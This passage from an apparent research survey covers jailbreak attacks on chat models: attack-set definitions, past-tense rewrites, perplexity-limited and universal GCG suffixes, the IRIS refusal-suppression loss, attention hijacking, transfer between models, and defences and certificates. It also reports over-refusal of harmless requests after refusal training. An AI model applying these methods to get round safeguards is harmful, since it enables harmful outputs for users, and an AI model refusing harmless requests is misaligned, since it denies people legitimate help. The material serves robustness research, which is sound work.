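Such a guarantee is useful only if the word lists contain substitutes that preserve meaning. In *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020) asked people whether the changes made by two well-known synonym attacks did so. The average scores were 3.28 and 2.70, on a scale where 4 means "agree" and 5 "strongly agree". One attack had turned a "riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" into a "baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike". When Morris and colleagues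 tightened one attack's limits to match human judgement, its success rate fell from over 80% to under 20%, so many of the apparent failures had come from changes that should not have been in the set. *Are Synonym Substitution Attacks Really Synonym Substitution Attacks?* (2022) finds similar faults in four common ways of choosing replacements. For instance, thesaurus lists include synonyms for the wrong sense of a word, and similarity scores let through words that change the meaning.

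*S-GBT* (2026) still certifies text classifiers against synonym swaps. One advantage of true synonyms for a chat model is that they keep a harmful request harmful, so a refusal remains the right target. But a set of synonym swaps contains no GCG suffixes, fictional scenarios or changes of sentence structure.

A limit on edit distance fails differently, because changing one word can make a harmless request harmful. "How do I open my car without a key?" is a normal question, but replacing "my" with "someone's" turns it into a likely request for help with theft. A model that learned to refuse every prompt within one word of the harmful question would refuse the harmless one too.

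### Suffixes and balls in embedding space

The suffix set is the easiest to write down. Xhonneux and colleagues define it as every prompt made by appending m tokens to the request:

$$T_{\text{suffix}}(x)=\{\,x;\delta\ :\ \delta\in\mathcal V^{m}\}$$

where the semicolon joins two strings and 𝒱 is the vocabulary. For GCG, m is 20, which gives about 10⁹⁰ candidates. Anyone can check whether a prompt belongs to the set. But nothing about attackers singles out 20 tokens, or the end of the prompt. Jain and colleagues point out that people don't normally inspect the prompts a language model receives, so there is little value in making an attack invisible. Its length is limited only by how much text the model can take in, which is usually far more than an attacker needs.

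A set of attacks that allows any short suffix on a harmful request can include harmless prompts. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025) note in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models* that 20 tokens are enough to ask the model to refuse and explain why the request is dangerous. The whole prompt is then harmless. This matters little in adversarial training, because the search favors suffixes that make a harmful answer more likely and will seldom choose one like this. It matters more for a guarantee that a detector will flag every prompt in the set, because some of those prompts should not be flagged.

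Xhonneux and colleagues train on a different set, which moves the embeddings of the request's own tokens. If E(vᵢ) is the embedding of the i-th token, the set is

$$T_{\text{cont}}(x)=\{(E(v_1)+\delta_1,\dots,E(v_n)+\delta_n):\ \|\delta_i\|_2\le\varepsilon\ \text{ for every } i\}$$

The radius ε of the embedding ball is set between 0.05 and 0.1 of the average length of an embedding, depending on the model. Like the ball used for images, it allows small gradient steps, but almost none of its points correspond to any text. Researchers can show people an altered image and ask what they see, but nobody can read an altered embedding, so there is no direct way to check that the ball preserves a request's meaning. The ball also keeps the number of tokens fixed, so it excludes suffixes and most rewrites.

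An attacker can change a model's internal representations only with access to its internals. In *Adversarial Alignment for LLMs Requires Simpler, Reproducible, and More Measurable Objectives*, Schwinn, Scholten and colleagues (2025) therefore regard attacks on these representations mainly as a tool for developers. The value of such attacks in training depends on whether robustness to them carries over to real text, which has to be tested experimentally.

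### Rewrites that keep the meaning

The closest text equivalent of the image ball would be the set of all rewrites of a request that keep its meaning. People could recognise many of its members, but no formula defines it. Past-tense rewrites show how hard it is to draw the boundary. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had an older OpenAI model turn 100 harmful requests into questions about how people did such things in the past. They tried 20 versions of each request and counted a success if any version drew a harmful answer. They repeated the test with the future tense. The table gives success rates as judged by GPT-4.

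| Model | Direct request | Past tense | Future tense |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 0% | 27% | 11% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 0% | 53% | 5% |
| GPT-4o | 1% | 88% | 61% |
| R2D2 | 23% | 98% | 94% |

Newer models have long since replaced the models tested, and under a stricter judge, past-tense requests succeeded 65% of the time on GPT-4o. But a single past-tense question still succeeded 57% of the time on that model, so the effect doesn't come only from repeated attempts. The R2D2 result is the most relevant to choosing the attack set, because training against GCG suffixes gave that model almost no protection against requests rephrased in the past tense.

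Whether the past-tense question belongs in the set is debatable. A historian might reasonably ask how people used to forge documents, and a general account would do little harm. Step-by-step instructions would do as much harm as if the user had asked for them directly. Some of the answers Andriushchenko and Flammarion got from OpenAI's o1 models were general and less useful to an attacker. A flat refusal is therefore not clearly the right training target for every such question.

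Training a model to refuse harmful requests written in the past tense can block this attack, but it also makes the model refuse more harmless requests. Andriushchenko and Flammarion trained GPT-3.5 Turbo to refuse past-tense versions of 50 harmful requests and tested it on 50 others. When these refusals made up 5% of the training data, the attack's success rate fell from 74% to 0%, but the model refused 22% of borderline but harmless requests, up from 3%. At 2%, the attack succeeded 24% of the time and the model refused 6% of the harmless requests. They expect that more data could improve this trade-off.

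Translation clearly preserves a request's meaning, although the translated request may share no tokens with the original. Andriushchenko and Flammarion observe that common training methods tend to carry refusals over to other languages but not to other tenses. A rewrite that changes every word can therefore be easier for a model to handle than one that changes a few, so the number of changed tokens is a poor predictor of which rewrites will work as attacks.

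The set also depends on the model, because more rewrites become usable as models learn to read them. A pixel bound, by contrast, is the same for every classifier. *Jailbreak-Tuning* (2025) reports that attacks using ciphers and less common languages often got past refusals but produced poorer answers than other attacks that got past them, probably because the models handled those encodings badly. The same attacks could become more dangerous as models improve. *Jailbroken Frontier Models Retain Their Capabilities* (2026) provides evidence that they do. It measured how much accuracy models lost on five benchmarks under 28 jailbreaks, and more capable models lost less under nearly all of them. Claude Opus 4.6 with extended thinking scored higher on every benchmark when jailbroken than Claude Sonnet 4.5 did on the unaltered questions.

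One could instead define the set by the attacker's purpose, as all prompts that elicit the harmful answer the attacker originally requested. This covers suffixes, changes of tense and translations, but it requires a judge to recognise such answers. Boreiko, Panfilov and colleagues (2024), in *An Interpretable N-gram Perplexity Threat Model for Large Language Model Jailbreaks*, point out that a perfect judge would amount to solving jailbreaking. Another way to avoid a sharp boundary is to sample attacks from the distribution of harmful prompts that people would naturally write.

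### Limits on computation and fluency

Jain and colleagues propose limiting the number of times the attacker may run the model, instead of restricting the prompt. Their own experiments allowed 513,000 runs spread over two models. This budget is a real constraint because GCG needs far more computation than image attacks, so a defence that sharply increases the computation required has some value even if attacks still exist. A budget also applies to every kind of attack and doesn't require anyone to judge whether two prompts mean the same thing.

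A compute budget limits what a particular search can find, but it doesn't define a set of prompts, because a better algorithm will find more with the same compute. A person can write an attack with no computation, and rewriting a request in the past tense takes one call to a cheap model. If an attack works on many requests, the compute used to find it is also spread over all of them.

Experiments with perplexity filters show that evidence that a defense works can quickly become outdated. Perplexity measures how hard a text is for a language model to predict, and it is high for the gibberish that GCG usually produces. Jain and colleagues changed GCG's objective to favor low perplexity as well. The search couldn't achieve both aims, and its success rate dropped. Boreiko and colleagues argue that this result gave a false sense of security, and they built stronger attacks under a similar limit.

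Their limit uses a bigram model, which predicts each token only from the one before it, using counts from a trillion tokens of text. For a window of eight tokens, the perplexity is

$$\mathrm{PPL}(w_1,\dots,w_8)=\left(\prod_{n=2}^{8}\frac{1}{P(w_n\mid w_{n-1})}\right)^{1/7}$$

A prompt may contain no window with a perplexity of 38,276 or more, a limit chosen so that 99.9% of natural text passes. This limit is very lenient, since a model that assigned equal probability to each of Llama 2's 32,000 tokens would give any text a perplexity of 32,000. It still blocked the original versions of the strongest attacks, so Boreiko and colleagues rewrote each attack to use only tokens that pass.

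The best of these attacks, a random search for a suffix inside a fixed template, succeeded 82% of the time under the limit and 89% without it, averaged over ten models. The limit lowered GCG's success rate from 28% to 24%. Two attacks that use language models to write fluent prompts did much worse than the random search, averaging 19% and 13% under the limit. Requiring natural-looking text therefore excludes surprisingly few suffix attacks. Boreiko and colleagues also count the arithmetic operations behind each attack, so that methods can be compared using equal amounts of computation.

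They avoided measuring perplexity with a large language model because each attack step would then take more compute, and the defended model might look more robust only because researchers could search less. Chen and colleagues give an example of such misleading robustness. Their strongest attack left nearly all the fixed defences they tested with about 0% robustness, but defences that randomly alter the prompt appeared to withstand it 62% to 88% of the time. They don't believe the higher figures, because a 20-token suffix can change the whole meaning of a request. The randomness probably just hinders the search. RobustBench excluded randomised defences for images because of the same problem.

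### Certified robustness within narrow sets

When an attack fails, a better one might still succeed. A certificate is a proof that no attack in a given set can change the outcome. Chen and colleagues produce certificates for a detector, a language model instructed to label prompts as harmful or safe, but they don't certify a chat model's answers.

One version of their method hides each token behind a mask with probability β, runs the detector on many masked copies of the prompt and averages the verdicts. Let p be the average for the original harmful request, where 1 means that the detector always recognises the harm. Suppose an attacker then replaces d tokens. With probability β^d the mask hides all of them, and the detector sees exactly what it would have seen without the attack. In the worst case it misses the harm in every other copy. The average under attack is therefore at least

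$$p-(1-\beta^{d})$$

With p = 1 and β = 0.1, this guarantees an average of 0.1 after one replacement, 0.01 after two and 0.0001 after four. The certificate is therefore useful only if the detector flags prompts at a very low average. Chen and colleagues set the threshold at 0.000046, or 46 masked copies in a million. At that threshold, with β = 0.1, the formula can cover at most four replacements. When they raised the threshold to 0.1, the average certified number of replacements fell to zero. They chose the low threshold using a set of harmless prompts, but this doesn't establish how often the detector would flag ordinary users.

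A related method replaces tokens at random instead of masking them. With GPT-4o as the detector and a million random copies of each of 50 harmful requests, it certified detection against an average of 2.02 replaced tokens. This is close to the most a certificate should cover for these requests. Chen and colleagues counted how many tokens someone would have to change to remove the harm from each request, and the average was about three, so the harm was sure to survive only about two changes (2.12 on average). If more changes are allowed, the set includes harmless requests, and a certificate that covered them would guarantee false alarms.

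Certificates have more room for improvement on longer prompts. When Chen and colleagues repeated each request five times, the limit set by meaning rose to 14.60 tokens, but the certificate for a Llama-3-8B detector reached only 6.62. In a separate test that imitated suffix attacks, the same detector was certified against an average of 6.41 replacements within a padded region after the start of the request, while GCG normally controls 20 tokens. The certificates also don't cover inserted or deleted tokens, so they give no guarantee against a suffix of arbitrary length.

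### The image bound is artificial too

Gilmer and colleagues argued in 2018 that the norm ball poorly describes real attacks on image classifiers. Shifting a picture sideways by one pixel is barely visible but usually counts as a large change under the norm. Two pictures at the same distance from an original can also look very different from each other. Gilmer and colleagues looked for a real system where an attacker would need an undetectable change and found no convincing example, since someone who wants a self-driving car to miss a stop sign, for instance, can knock the sign over.

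"Motivating the Rules of the Game for Adversarial Example Research" sorts attackers by what the altered input must preserve. Someone illegally streaming a boxing match can crop or distort the video as long as viewers can still enjoy it. A spammer has more freedom and can write any message that delivers the advertisement. A jailbreaker is in much the same position and can use any prompt that produces the desired answer. On this view, an unbounded attack set is normal in security, and the norm ball of small perturbations used for images is the exception.

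Gilmer and colleagues also tested how far robustness inside the ball extends beyond it. Mądry and colleagues' network for handwritten digits had withstood many attacks within its pixel limit, but changing only the background, which left the digit readable, reduced its accuracy to 0%. Drawing a line across the image at a random angle also fooled the network, after a median of six tries.

Rando and colleagues accept that the norm ball is only a proxy. They call robustness inside it necessary but not sufficient, and value the ball because it let researchers compare methods under the same rules. The RobustBench tables depend on such rules. Gilmer and colleagues agree that clear rules encouraged follow-up research, but add that the best solutions didn't seem to generalise beyond the ball.

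Researchers can also check a bounded image attack by removing the bound. Schwinn and colleagues explain that the unbounded attack should always succeed, because the attacker can substitute a different picture. If it fails, something is wrong with the test. This check isn't available for chat models, where even unbounded prompt attacks can fail unless people put considerable work into them.

Schwinn and colleagues recommend studying simpler problems alongside the full one, such as training a model to keep a key secret unless the prompt contains a hidden trigger. Researchers would then know that a successful attack exists and could recognise it without a judge. Rando and colleagues also favour narrow, well-defined problems for scientific work, and suggest attacks limited to a fixed-length prefix as one example. The main objection, which Schwinn and colleagues acknowledge, is that progress on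 such problems may not carry over to real attacks. The past-tense attack supports this objection, since people found it by rewording requests by hand and the automatic searches of the time had missed it.

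## Universal attacks across requests and across models

The attack sets that researchers define for images and text usually let the attacker choose a different change for every input, but a real attacker would rather find one string and reuse it. A universal attack is one fixed change to the prompt that works on many different requests. A transferable attack is found on one model and also works on others. Researchers often call both properties "universal". For example, *Universal Adversarial Triggers Are Not Universal* (Meade, Patel and Reddy, 2024) tests whether a string found on one model transfers to others.

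### Many requests and many models

An attack can have either property without the other:

| | Works on one model | Works on many models |
|---|---|---|
| **Works on one request** | A typical GCG suffix found for a single request | A natural-sounding prompt written to draw out one particular harmful answer |
| **Works on many requests** | A "soft prompt", a run of learned vectors placed before any request | A GCG suffix optimised on 25 requests and several open models at once |

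An attack can be universal across requests and across models to varying degrees. For example, a suffix may work on a third of requests and on two models out of five. A universal attack must also make the same change to every request. Rewriting requests in the past tense works on many of them, but it changes each one differently, so it is a general method and not a universal attack in this sense.

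Hu and colleagues explain transfer by asking whether an attack exploits the training data or one model's quirks. Let q(x, y) be the probability that prompt x and answer y occur together in natural language, and let p_θ(x, y) be a model's version of it. Adding up over the set H of harmful answers gives

$$\tilde p_\theta(x)=\sum_{y\in H}p_\theta(x,y)$$

with q̃(x) as the counterpart for natural language. The two kinds of prompt are then

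$$\text{data-specific:}\quad \tilde q(x)\text{ is high, and }\ \tilde p_{\theta_i}(x)\approx\tilde q(x)\ \text{ for every model } i$$

$$\text{model-specific:}\quad \tilde p_{\theta_1}(x)>\tilde q(x)\ \text{ and }\ \tilde p_{\theta_2}(x)\ll\tilde p_{\theta_1}(x)$$

A data-specific prompt is one that harmful text would naturally follow. Most models are trained on similar text, so most of them learn this connection. A model-specific prompt exploits a quirk of one model and usually doesn't work on another.

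Hu and colleagues tested whether attacks found on Llama-3-8B also work on five other models, two of them trained to resist attacks. Prompts from a diffusion language model, which can write a prompt to fit a given answer, transferred far better than GCG suffixes or random variations of a prompt. Hu and colleagues use these diffusion-generated prompts as training data in distributional adversarial training.

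The definition is hard to apply directly because p̃(x) is the probability of the prompt multiplied by the probability of a harmful answer to it. A gibberish prompt is so improbable that its p̃(x) is very low even on the model it breaks. In practice, researchers test whether a prompt is model-specific by trying it on other models.

### Why one suffix should not beat a suffix for each request

Let L(x + δ) be the damage that attack δ does on request x, such as the probability of a harmful answer. A universal attacker picks one δ for all requests, while a request-specific attacker picks the best δ for each. Their best results obey

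$$\max_{\delta}\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[L(x+\delta)\big]\;\le\;\mathbb{E}_{x}\big[\max_{\delta}\,L(x+\delta)\big]$$

The best universal attack does no more damage on any single request than the best attack for that request, because the request-specific attacker could have chosen the same string. Its average damage across requests is therefore also no greater than that of the best request-specific attacks.

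Suppose there are only three requests and three suffixes, with these probabilities of a harmful answer:

| | Suffix A | Suffix B | Suffix C | Best for this request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Request 1 | 0.9 | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.9 |
| Request 2 | 0.2 | 0.7 | 0.3 | 0.7 |
| Request 3 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 0.8 | 0.8 |
| Average | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

The universal attacker chooses B and gets 0.6, while the request-specific attacker uses A, B and C in turn and gets 0.8. These values would be equal only if one suffix were best for every request.

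A model that withstands every request-specific attack in a set therefore also withstands every universal attack in it, but the reverse doesn't hold. If a defender blocks suffix B, the universal attacker's average falls from 0.6 to 0.4, while the request-specific attacker's falls only from 0.8 to 0.67.

### Universal perturbations of images

The idea began with image classifiers. Moosavi-Dezfooli, Fawzi and colleagues (2016), in *Universal adversarial perturbations*, looked for a single pattern v that changes a network's label k(x) for most images x:

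$$\|v\|_\infty\le\xi\qquad\text{and}\qquad \Pr_{x}\big[k(x+v)\ne k(x)\big]\ge 1-\rho$$

where ξ limits the size of the pattern and ρ is the share of images allowed to escape. Their algorithm adds the current pattern to each image in a sample. If the label stays the same, the algorithm finds the smallest extra change that would alter it, adds that change to the pattern, and trims the pattern back to the limit. It goes through the sample several times.

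The patterns, computed from 10,000 ImageNet images and limited to changing each pixel by 10 on the 0 to 255 scale, changed the labels of 77.8% to 93.7% of unseen images on six networks of the time. A pattern computed from only 500 images, fewer than one for each of the thousand classes, still fooled one network on over 30% of unseen images. The pattern made for each network also fooled the other five on 39.2% to 74.0% of images, and Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues called the patterns "doubly universal".

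They traced this to a regularity in the classifiers. For each image, they computed the smallest step that changes its label, and most of these steps lay close to a small subspace. If the steps had pointed in unrelated directions, a universal pattern would have had to be about as large as random noise with the same effect, which is at least ten times the size that was actually needed. On one network, a random vector of a given length changed the label of 10% of images, while one of the same length from a 100-dimensional subspace changed nearly 38%. The optimised pattern changed 85%.

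Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues also tried training a network to resist universal patterns. They computed ten patterns for the network, added one of the ten to each of about half the training images, and trained for five more passes through the data. A newly computed pattern still fooled the network on 76.2% of images, down from 93.7%. When they repeated the procedure with ten new patterns, the rate rose to 80.0%, and further rounds never brought it below 76.2%.

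Shafahi, Najibi and colleagues (2018), in *Universal Adversarial Training*, instead let the pattern change along with the network. Their objective is Mądry's with the average and the maximisation swapped:

$$\min_{\theta}\;\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon}\;\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)}\big[L(\theta,\,x+\delta,\,y)\big]$$

Shafahi and colleagues train against universal perturbations by keeping one pattern throughout training. For each batch of images, they update the weights once with the pattern in place, then move the pattern one step in the direction that raises the batch's average loss and project it back inside the bound. Earlier researchers had thought such training impractical because each weight update seemed to require computing a new universal pattern from scratch. Shafahi and colleagues' method takes twice as much compute as ordinary training, and a variant that updates the weights and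 the pattern at the same time adds almost no compute.

| Training of a CIFAR-10 network | Clean accuracy | Accuracy under universal attack |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 95.2% | 9.2% |
| One-step attack on each image | 91.42% | 51.0% |
| PGD attack on each image | 87.25% | 86.1% |
| Universal pattern | 93.50% | 91.8% |

The network trained with PGD loses only about one percentage point of accuracy to the universal attack, as the inequality would suggest. Its accuracy under that attack is still lower than the universally trained network's because its clean accuracy is lower. Training against universal attacks takes much less compute and reduces clean accuracy much less, but the inequality does not guarantee that the resulting network will resist attacks tailored to each image.

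Shafahi and colleagues cap the loss on each image when they search for universal attacks, a precaution that is also relevant to text. Without the cap, the loss on a single image has no upper limit, so a pattern could maximise the average loss by making the network extremely wrong about one image without affecting the rest.

### From text triggers to multi-request GCG

Wallace and colleagues brought the idea to text in 2019 with universal triggers, short phrases that push a model towards a chosen output whatever text they accompany. They attacked classifiers, question-answering systems and the early language model GPT-2. *Universal Adversarial Triggers* (2026) gives the example of a single word that, placed before a negative text, makes a sentiment classifier call it positive. *A Sweet Rabbit Hole by DARCY* (2020) writes the search for a trigger S as

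$$\min_{S}\;-\sum_{i:\,y_i\ne c}\log f_c(S\oplus x_i)$$

where c is the label the attacker wants, f_c is the probability the model gives it, and ⊕ joins two strings. The sum leaves out texts that already have label c. The search starts from a neutral phrase and replaces its tokens, keeping several promising candidates at each stage. Because it updates the tokens separately, triggers of several words tend to be nonsense.

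Zou and colleagues extended GCG to many requests in the same way. The search first scales down large gradients so that no single request dominates, much like the cap on image losses. It then adds up the gradients from all the requests to shortlist token swaps, and keeps the swap with the lowest total loss. It starts with one request and adds the next only when the suffix works on all the earlier ones, which gave better results than using all the requests from the start.

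A suffix optimised on 25 requests succeeded on 98% of 100 new requests with Vicuna-7B and on 84% with Llama-2-7B-Chat. The search needs at most about 6.4 million runs of the model, 25 times as many as a search for one request. The suffix can then be added to any further request without another search.

### When one suffix beats request-by-request search

On Llama-2, GCG unexpectedly succeeded less often with a separate suffix for each request (56%) than with a single suffix on held-out requests (84%). The older method AutoPrompt gave the expected order, with 45% for separate suffixes and 35% for one universal suffix.

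Huang, Shah and colleagues (2025), in *Stronger Universal and Transferable Attacks by Suppressing Refusals*, found that a single suffix can outperform suffixes made for each request, even when that suffix was optimized for only one request. They ran ordinary GCG once for each of 50 requests and then tried every suffix on all 50. On Llama-2, suffixes used on their own requests succeeded 34% of the time, while the best single suffix succeeded on 88% of the requests. On Llama-3 the figures were 2% and 18%. On all five models they tested, the best suffix beat the average suffix, which in turn beat the one made for the request.

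A perfect search for each request would do at least as well as any single suffix used on all of them, but a poor search can do worse. In the example with three suffixes, suppose the search returns C for request 1, A for request 2 and B for request 3. The request-specific attacker then averages 0.27, less than half of what suffix B achieves alone. Huang and colleagues offer three reasons why this happens with GCG. Its results vary a lot with the random seed, so picking the best of 50 suffixes benefits from luck. Some requests reliably yield stronger suffixes than others. Finally, GCG optimizes for an agreeable opening phrase, and this target may lead the search to poor solutions.

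Choosing the best suffix on the same requests used to score it inflates its score somewhat, but this can't explain why even the average suffix did better than the tailored one. A more serious problem is that the inequality holds only when the search and the scoring use the same measure. GCG maximises the probability of an opening phrase, while a judge scores the whole answer. The reversal could therefore come from a poor optimisation target as well as from a poor search.

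A new attack by Huang and colleagues, called IRIS, suggests that the target matters a great deal. It uses the "refusal direction", which is the difference between a model's average internal state on harmful prompts and its average state on harmless ones. Removing this direction makes a model refuse less. If r̂ is the refusal direction and h an internal state at the last token of the prompt, IRIS minimises

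$$-(1-\beta)\log p_\theta(y\mid x+\delta)\;+\;\beta\sum_{h}(\hat r\cdot h)^2$$

The first term is GCG's usual loss, except that the target y is the answer the model would give with the refusal direction removed. The second term penalises internal states that point along the refusal direction. With this loss and the same GCG search, tailored suffixes succeeded on 58% of requests on Llama-3, up from 2%, so the earlier figure had far understated what suffixes could achieve.

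*FlipJev* (Liu, Wang and Xiao, October 2026) comes closer to testing the search alone. Its target is Jev, a commercial model that takes a developer's question and a document and returns a probability for each permitted answer instead of writing text. The attack appends at most 32 tokens to the document and tries to turn a correct "yes" into "no". The suffix may not contain words that name the subject of the question, so the right answer stays the same. The search maximises the probability of "no", and an attack counts as successful when "no" becomes the more likely answer, so search and score use nearly the same measure.

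Across nine datasets, a separate search for each document flipped 58 of 180 answers (32%). One universal suffix per dataset, found using ten documents, flipped 114 of 264 answers on new documents (43%). A neutral note flipped none. The universal suffix did better on only four of the nine datasets, but on one of these, a collection of encyclopedia entries, it flipped 63% of answers, compared with 5% for the separate searches.

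The comparison isn't quite fair, because the universal search could test 5,000 candidates on ten documents each, while each separate search could test only 2,000 candidates on one document. The success rate of the separate searches was also still rising when they stopped. Clearly, 2,000 queries were not enough to find the worst suffix for a document, and a larger budget might close the gap.

The inner maximisation is unsolved for text, even for a single request. Unlike PGD on images, GCG reaches very different results from different random starts, so a model trained on GCG suffixes is trained on attacks much weaker than the worst ones available.

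### How universal suffixes take over the start of an answer

A universal suffix must work in a way that hardly depends on the request. *Why do universal adversarial attacks work on large language models?* (2023) suggested that a trigger works because the model represents it much like meaningful text. In GPT-2, the triggers' representations were close to those of the offensive sentences used as search targets. This explanation may fit triggers aimed at one kind of text, but it's less clear how it would apply to a suffix that draws out answers on any subject.

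In *Universal Jailbreak Suffixes Are Strong Attention Hijackers*, Ben-Tov, Geva and Sharif (2025) used GCG to make 1,200 suffixes for Gemma2-2B, a small Google model, optimising each on one request. They then tested the suffixes on 741 harmful requests. Most worked on over 2% of the requests, and the strongest worked on 20% to 60%.

A chat program inserts a few fixed tokens between the user's message and the model's answer to open the model's turn. The model's attention carries information from earlier tokens to later ones. When Ben-Tov and colleagues blocked attention from the attack suffix to these fixed tokens, almost every successful attack failed. Blocking attention from the suffix to other parts of the text seldom had as large an effect. When they copied the attention outputs at the fixed tokens from successful attacks into failed ones, most of the failed attacks succeeded.

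To measure a suffix's influence, they split the attention output a at the last fixed token into the parts that come from different stretches of the prompt. If a_T is the part from stretch T, its dominance is

$$D_T=\frac{\langle a_T,\,a\rangle}{\|a\|^2}$$

The scores of all the stretches add up to 1, so a suffix that scores 0.9 supplies nine tenths of what attention adds at that point. GCG suffixes scored about one and a half times as high as other kinds of suffix, including handwritten jailbreaks, and the contribution of the harmful request nearly vanished. Ben-Tov and colleagues call this hijacking. It could plausibly explain universality, because if the request has little effect on how the model begins its reply, the model would begin in much the same way for different requests. The model can still attend to the request while it generates the rest of the reply.

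Across 350 suffixes, those that hijacked more strongly tended to be more universal (a rank correlation of 0.55 in the layer with the strongest link). The trend also appeared among prompts that the model refused, so it isn't just a by-product of success. Rewarding hijacking during a single-request search raised the average share of requests on which a suffix worked from 11% to 21% on Gemma2 and from 2% to 9% on Llama-3.1-8B. The gain was smaller on Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model from Alibaba, where the share rose from 35% to 39%.

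The same finding suggests a defence that needs no training. Each time the model runs, a program ranks the contributions from the user's tokens to the fixed tokens by the attention they receive, and shrinks the top 1% to a tenth of their size. The table gives the results on 1,500 GCG prompts.

| Model | GCG success before | GCG success after | Change on general knowledge questions |
|---|---|---|---|
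| Gemma2-2B | 60.0% | 9.3% | −1.0 points |
| Qwen2.5-1.5B | 60.0% | 16.3% | −0.6 points |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 60.0% | 23.7% | −0.6 points |

The quality of answers to ordinary instructions fell by at most 2.2 points. However, these suffixes came from a search against the undefended models, so the low success rates may not hold against an attacker who knows about the defence. Such an attacker could search for suffixes that spread their influence over many weaker contributions.

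### When attacks transfer between models

In the first reports of transfer, Zou and colleagues optimised a suffix on Vicuna and Guanaco, two families of small open models, and tested it with 388 requests on commercial models from 2023. It succeeded on 47.4% of requests with GPT-3.5, 29.1% with GPT-4 and 37.6% with Claude 1, but only 1.8% with Claude 2. When an attack counted as successful if any of four suffixes worked, the rate on GPT-3.5 rose to 86.6%. Zou and colleagues suspected that the GPT models were especially vulnerable because Vicuna was trained on ChatGPT's answers. Running the search for longer eventually made transfer worse, which suggests that the suffix was overfitting to the models it was optimised on.

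Meade and colleagues then tested whether attacks transferred among 13 open models and found that transfer was inconsistent. Models trained on preferences between answers were far harder to jailbreak than models trained only on example answers.

Part of the disagreement is about which suffix to count. Huang and colleagues confirm that under a tenth of single-request suffixes are strongly universal and transferable, but an attacker needs only one. Choosing the best universal suffix raised GCG's transfer rate from 22% to 82% on one version of Mistral, a small open model, and from 50% to 94% on Vicuna. Transfer to Llama-2 and Llama-3 improved but stayed relatively low.

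The form of the prompt matters as well. Huang and colleagues took attacks found on Llama-3 and tried the best of each kind on 50 new requests:

| Attack found on Llama-3 | GPT-3.5 Turbo | GPT-4 | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 20% | 0% | 2% |
| GCG with the IRIS loss | 86% | 30% | 22% |
| AutoDAN | 72% | 14% | 56% |
| AutoDAN with the IRIS loss | 90% | 52% | 76% |

AutoDAN prompts, which are built from a handwritten jailbreak, transferred to GPT-4o far better than GCG's gibberish suffixes did. This is consistent with the idea that natural prompts exploit what models learn from shared data. But gibberish suffixes optimized with the IRIS loss reached an 86% attack success rate on GPT-3.5 Turbo, so unnatural strings aren't always model-specific. The target models have all since been superseded.

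Ball, Hasrati and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Understanding the Transferability of Adversarial Suffixes in Large Language Models*, looked for properties that predict which suffixes will transfer. For each of four small models, they generated 10,000 GCG suffixes, 100 for each of 100 requests, and tested them on the other requests. Some suffixes failed on their own request but worked on others, which is another sign that GCG's search is imperfect.

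Similarity in meaning between the original request and the new one barely predicted whether a suffix would succeed on the new one. On three of the four models, the best predictor was how far the suffix pushed the model's internal state away from the refusal direction. With the other factors at their average values, one standard deviation of extra push multiplied the odds of success by about 3 on Llama-3.2-1B and about 37 on Llama-2. On Vicuna, how strongly the request pointed along the refusal direction mattered more. Adding the push to GCG's loss raised the success rate on Llama-3.2 only from 1.4% to 2.1%.

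Suffixes found on Llama-3.2 worked on the less resistant Qwen-2.5 much more often than suffixes found on Qwen-2.5 worked on Llama-3.2. Successes in the second direction were too few to explain statistically.

Attacks on a model's internal vectors seldom transfer between models, and Gupta, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding Adversarial Transfer*, explain why with a simple mathematical example. One network computes f(x) = w·φ(x), where φ(x) is its internal representation of the input x. A second network uses the representation Q⁻¹φ(x) and the readout Qᵀw, where Q is an invertible matrix. The two networks give the same output for every input, so any change to the input affects both equally. But adding a vector δ to each network's representation changes the first network's output by w·δ and the second's by w·(Qδ), which generally differ.

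If Q is a random rotation in H dimensions and δ is the best attack on the first network, then the harm δ does to the second network, divided by the harm it does to the first, has mean zero and variance 1/H. With 4,096 dimensions, a common number for small language models, the typical size of this fraction is 1/64, and half the time δ helps the second network.

Experiments mostly agree with this account, although real models don't compute identical functions. Gupta and colleagues trained soft prompts of 80 vectors that jailbroke one model on many requests. The same vectors did almost nothing to other models with embeddings of the same length, except where the models' representations were closely aligned. *When Do Universal Image Jailbreaks Transfer Between Vision-Language Models?* studied more than 40 models that accept images as well as text. It reports that one image can jailbreak a model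 on many requests, but images that also work on other models are extremely hard to find. Text suffixes that Gupta and colleagues optimised on pairs of vision-language models did transfer, although success on other models ranged from 0% to 100%.

### Defending against suffixes nobody has found yet

Finding a universal prompt takes a lot of computation, but once one person has run the search, anyone can copy the result. Jev illustrates how far this reuse can extend, because one model serves many applications that differ only in their question. Liu and colleagues found a suffix using full scientific papers and a question about computer science, and without further search it flipped 90% to 100% of the answers in five other datasets, whose questions covered subjects such as sport and chemistry. Most suffixes transferred less well, and the average flip rate across all pairs of datasets was 18%.

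Huang and colleagues recommend that defenders reuse attacks too, by testing a model with every available suffix, including those made for other requests and other models. On a version of Llama-3 that its developers had specially trained to resist jailbreaks, their best single suffix succeeded on 25% of HarmBench requests. Trying all 50 of their suffixes on each request raised the success rate to 65%.

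But passing such a test is little evidence that a model resists suffixes that aren't on the list. Before attacking Jev with a search, Liu and colleagues tried common prompt injections on it in 10,240 paired tests, and none changed a correct answer. Their search then found universal suffixes for the same model, drawing on a vocabulary of only about 110 ordinary words. There are also many universal attacks to find. Moosavi-Dezfooli and colleagues computed five patterns for one image network by changing only the order of the sample, and every pair was nearly perpendicular, so training a network to ignore one of them may not help much against the others.

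A defender has to search for universal attacks again after each change to the model. A search that finds none is weak evidence that a language model resists them, because the same search with a better loss function may succeed, as IRIS did on Llama-3.

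## Adversarial training with token suffixes found by search

Training a model on suffix attacks means searching for new ones throughout training, as the weights change. This repeated search is practical for images, but for text it takes so much computation that Jain and colleagues trained on a fixed set of human-written prompts instead, with little effect. Later researchers have trained small chat models on GCG suffixes, reducing the computation mainly by reusing earlier searches and keeping the suffixes short.

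### Why the search is slow

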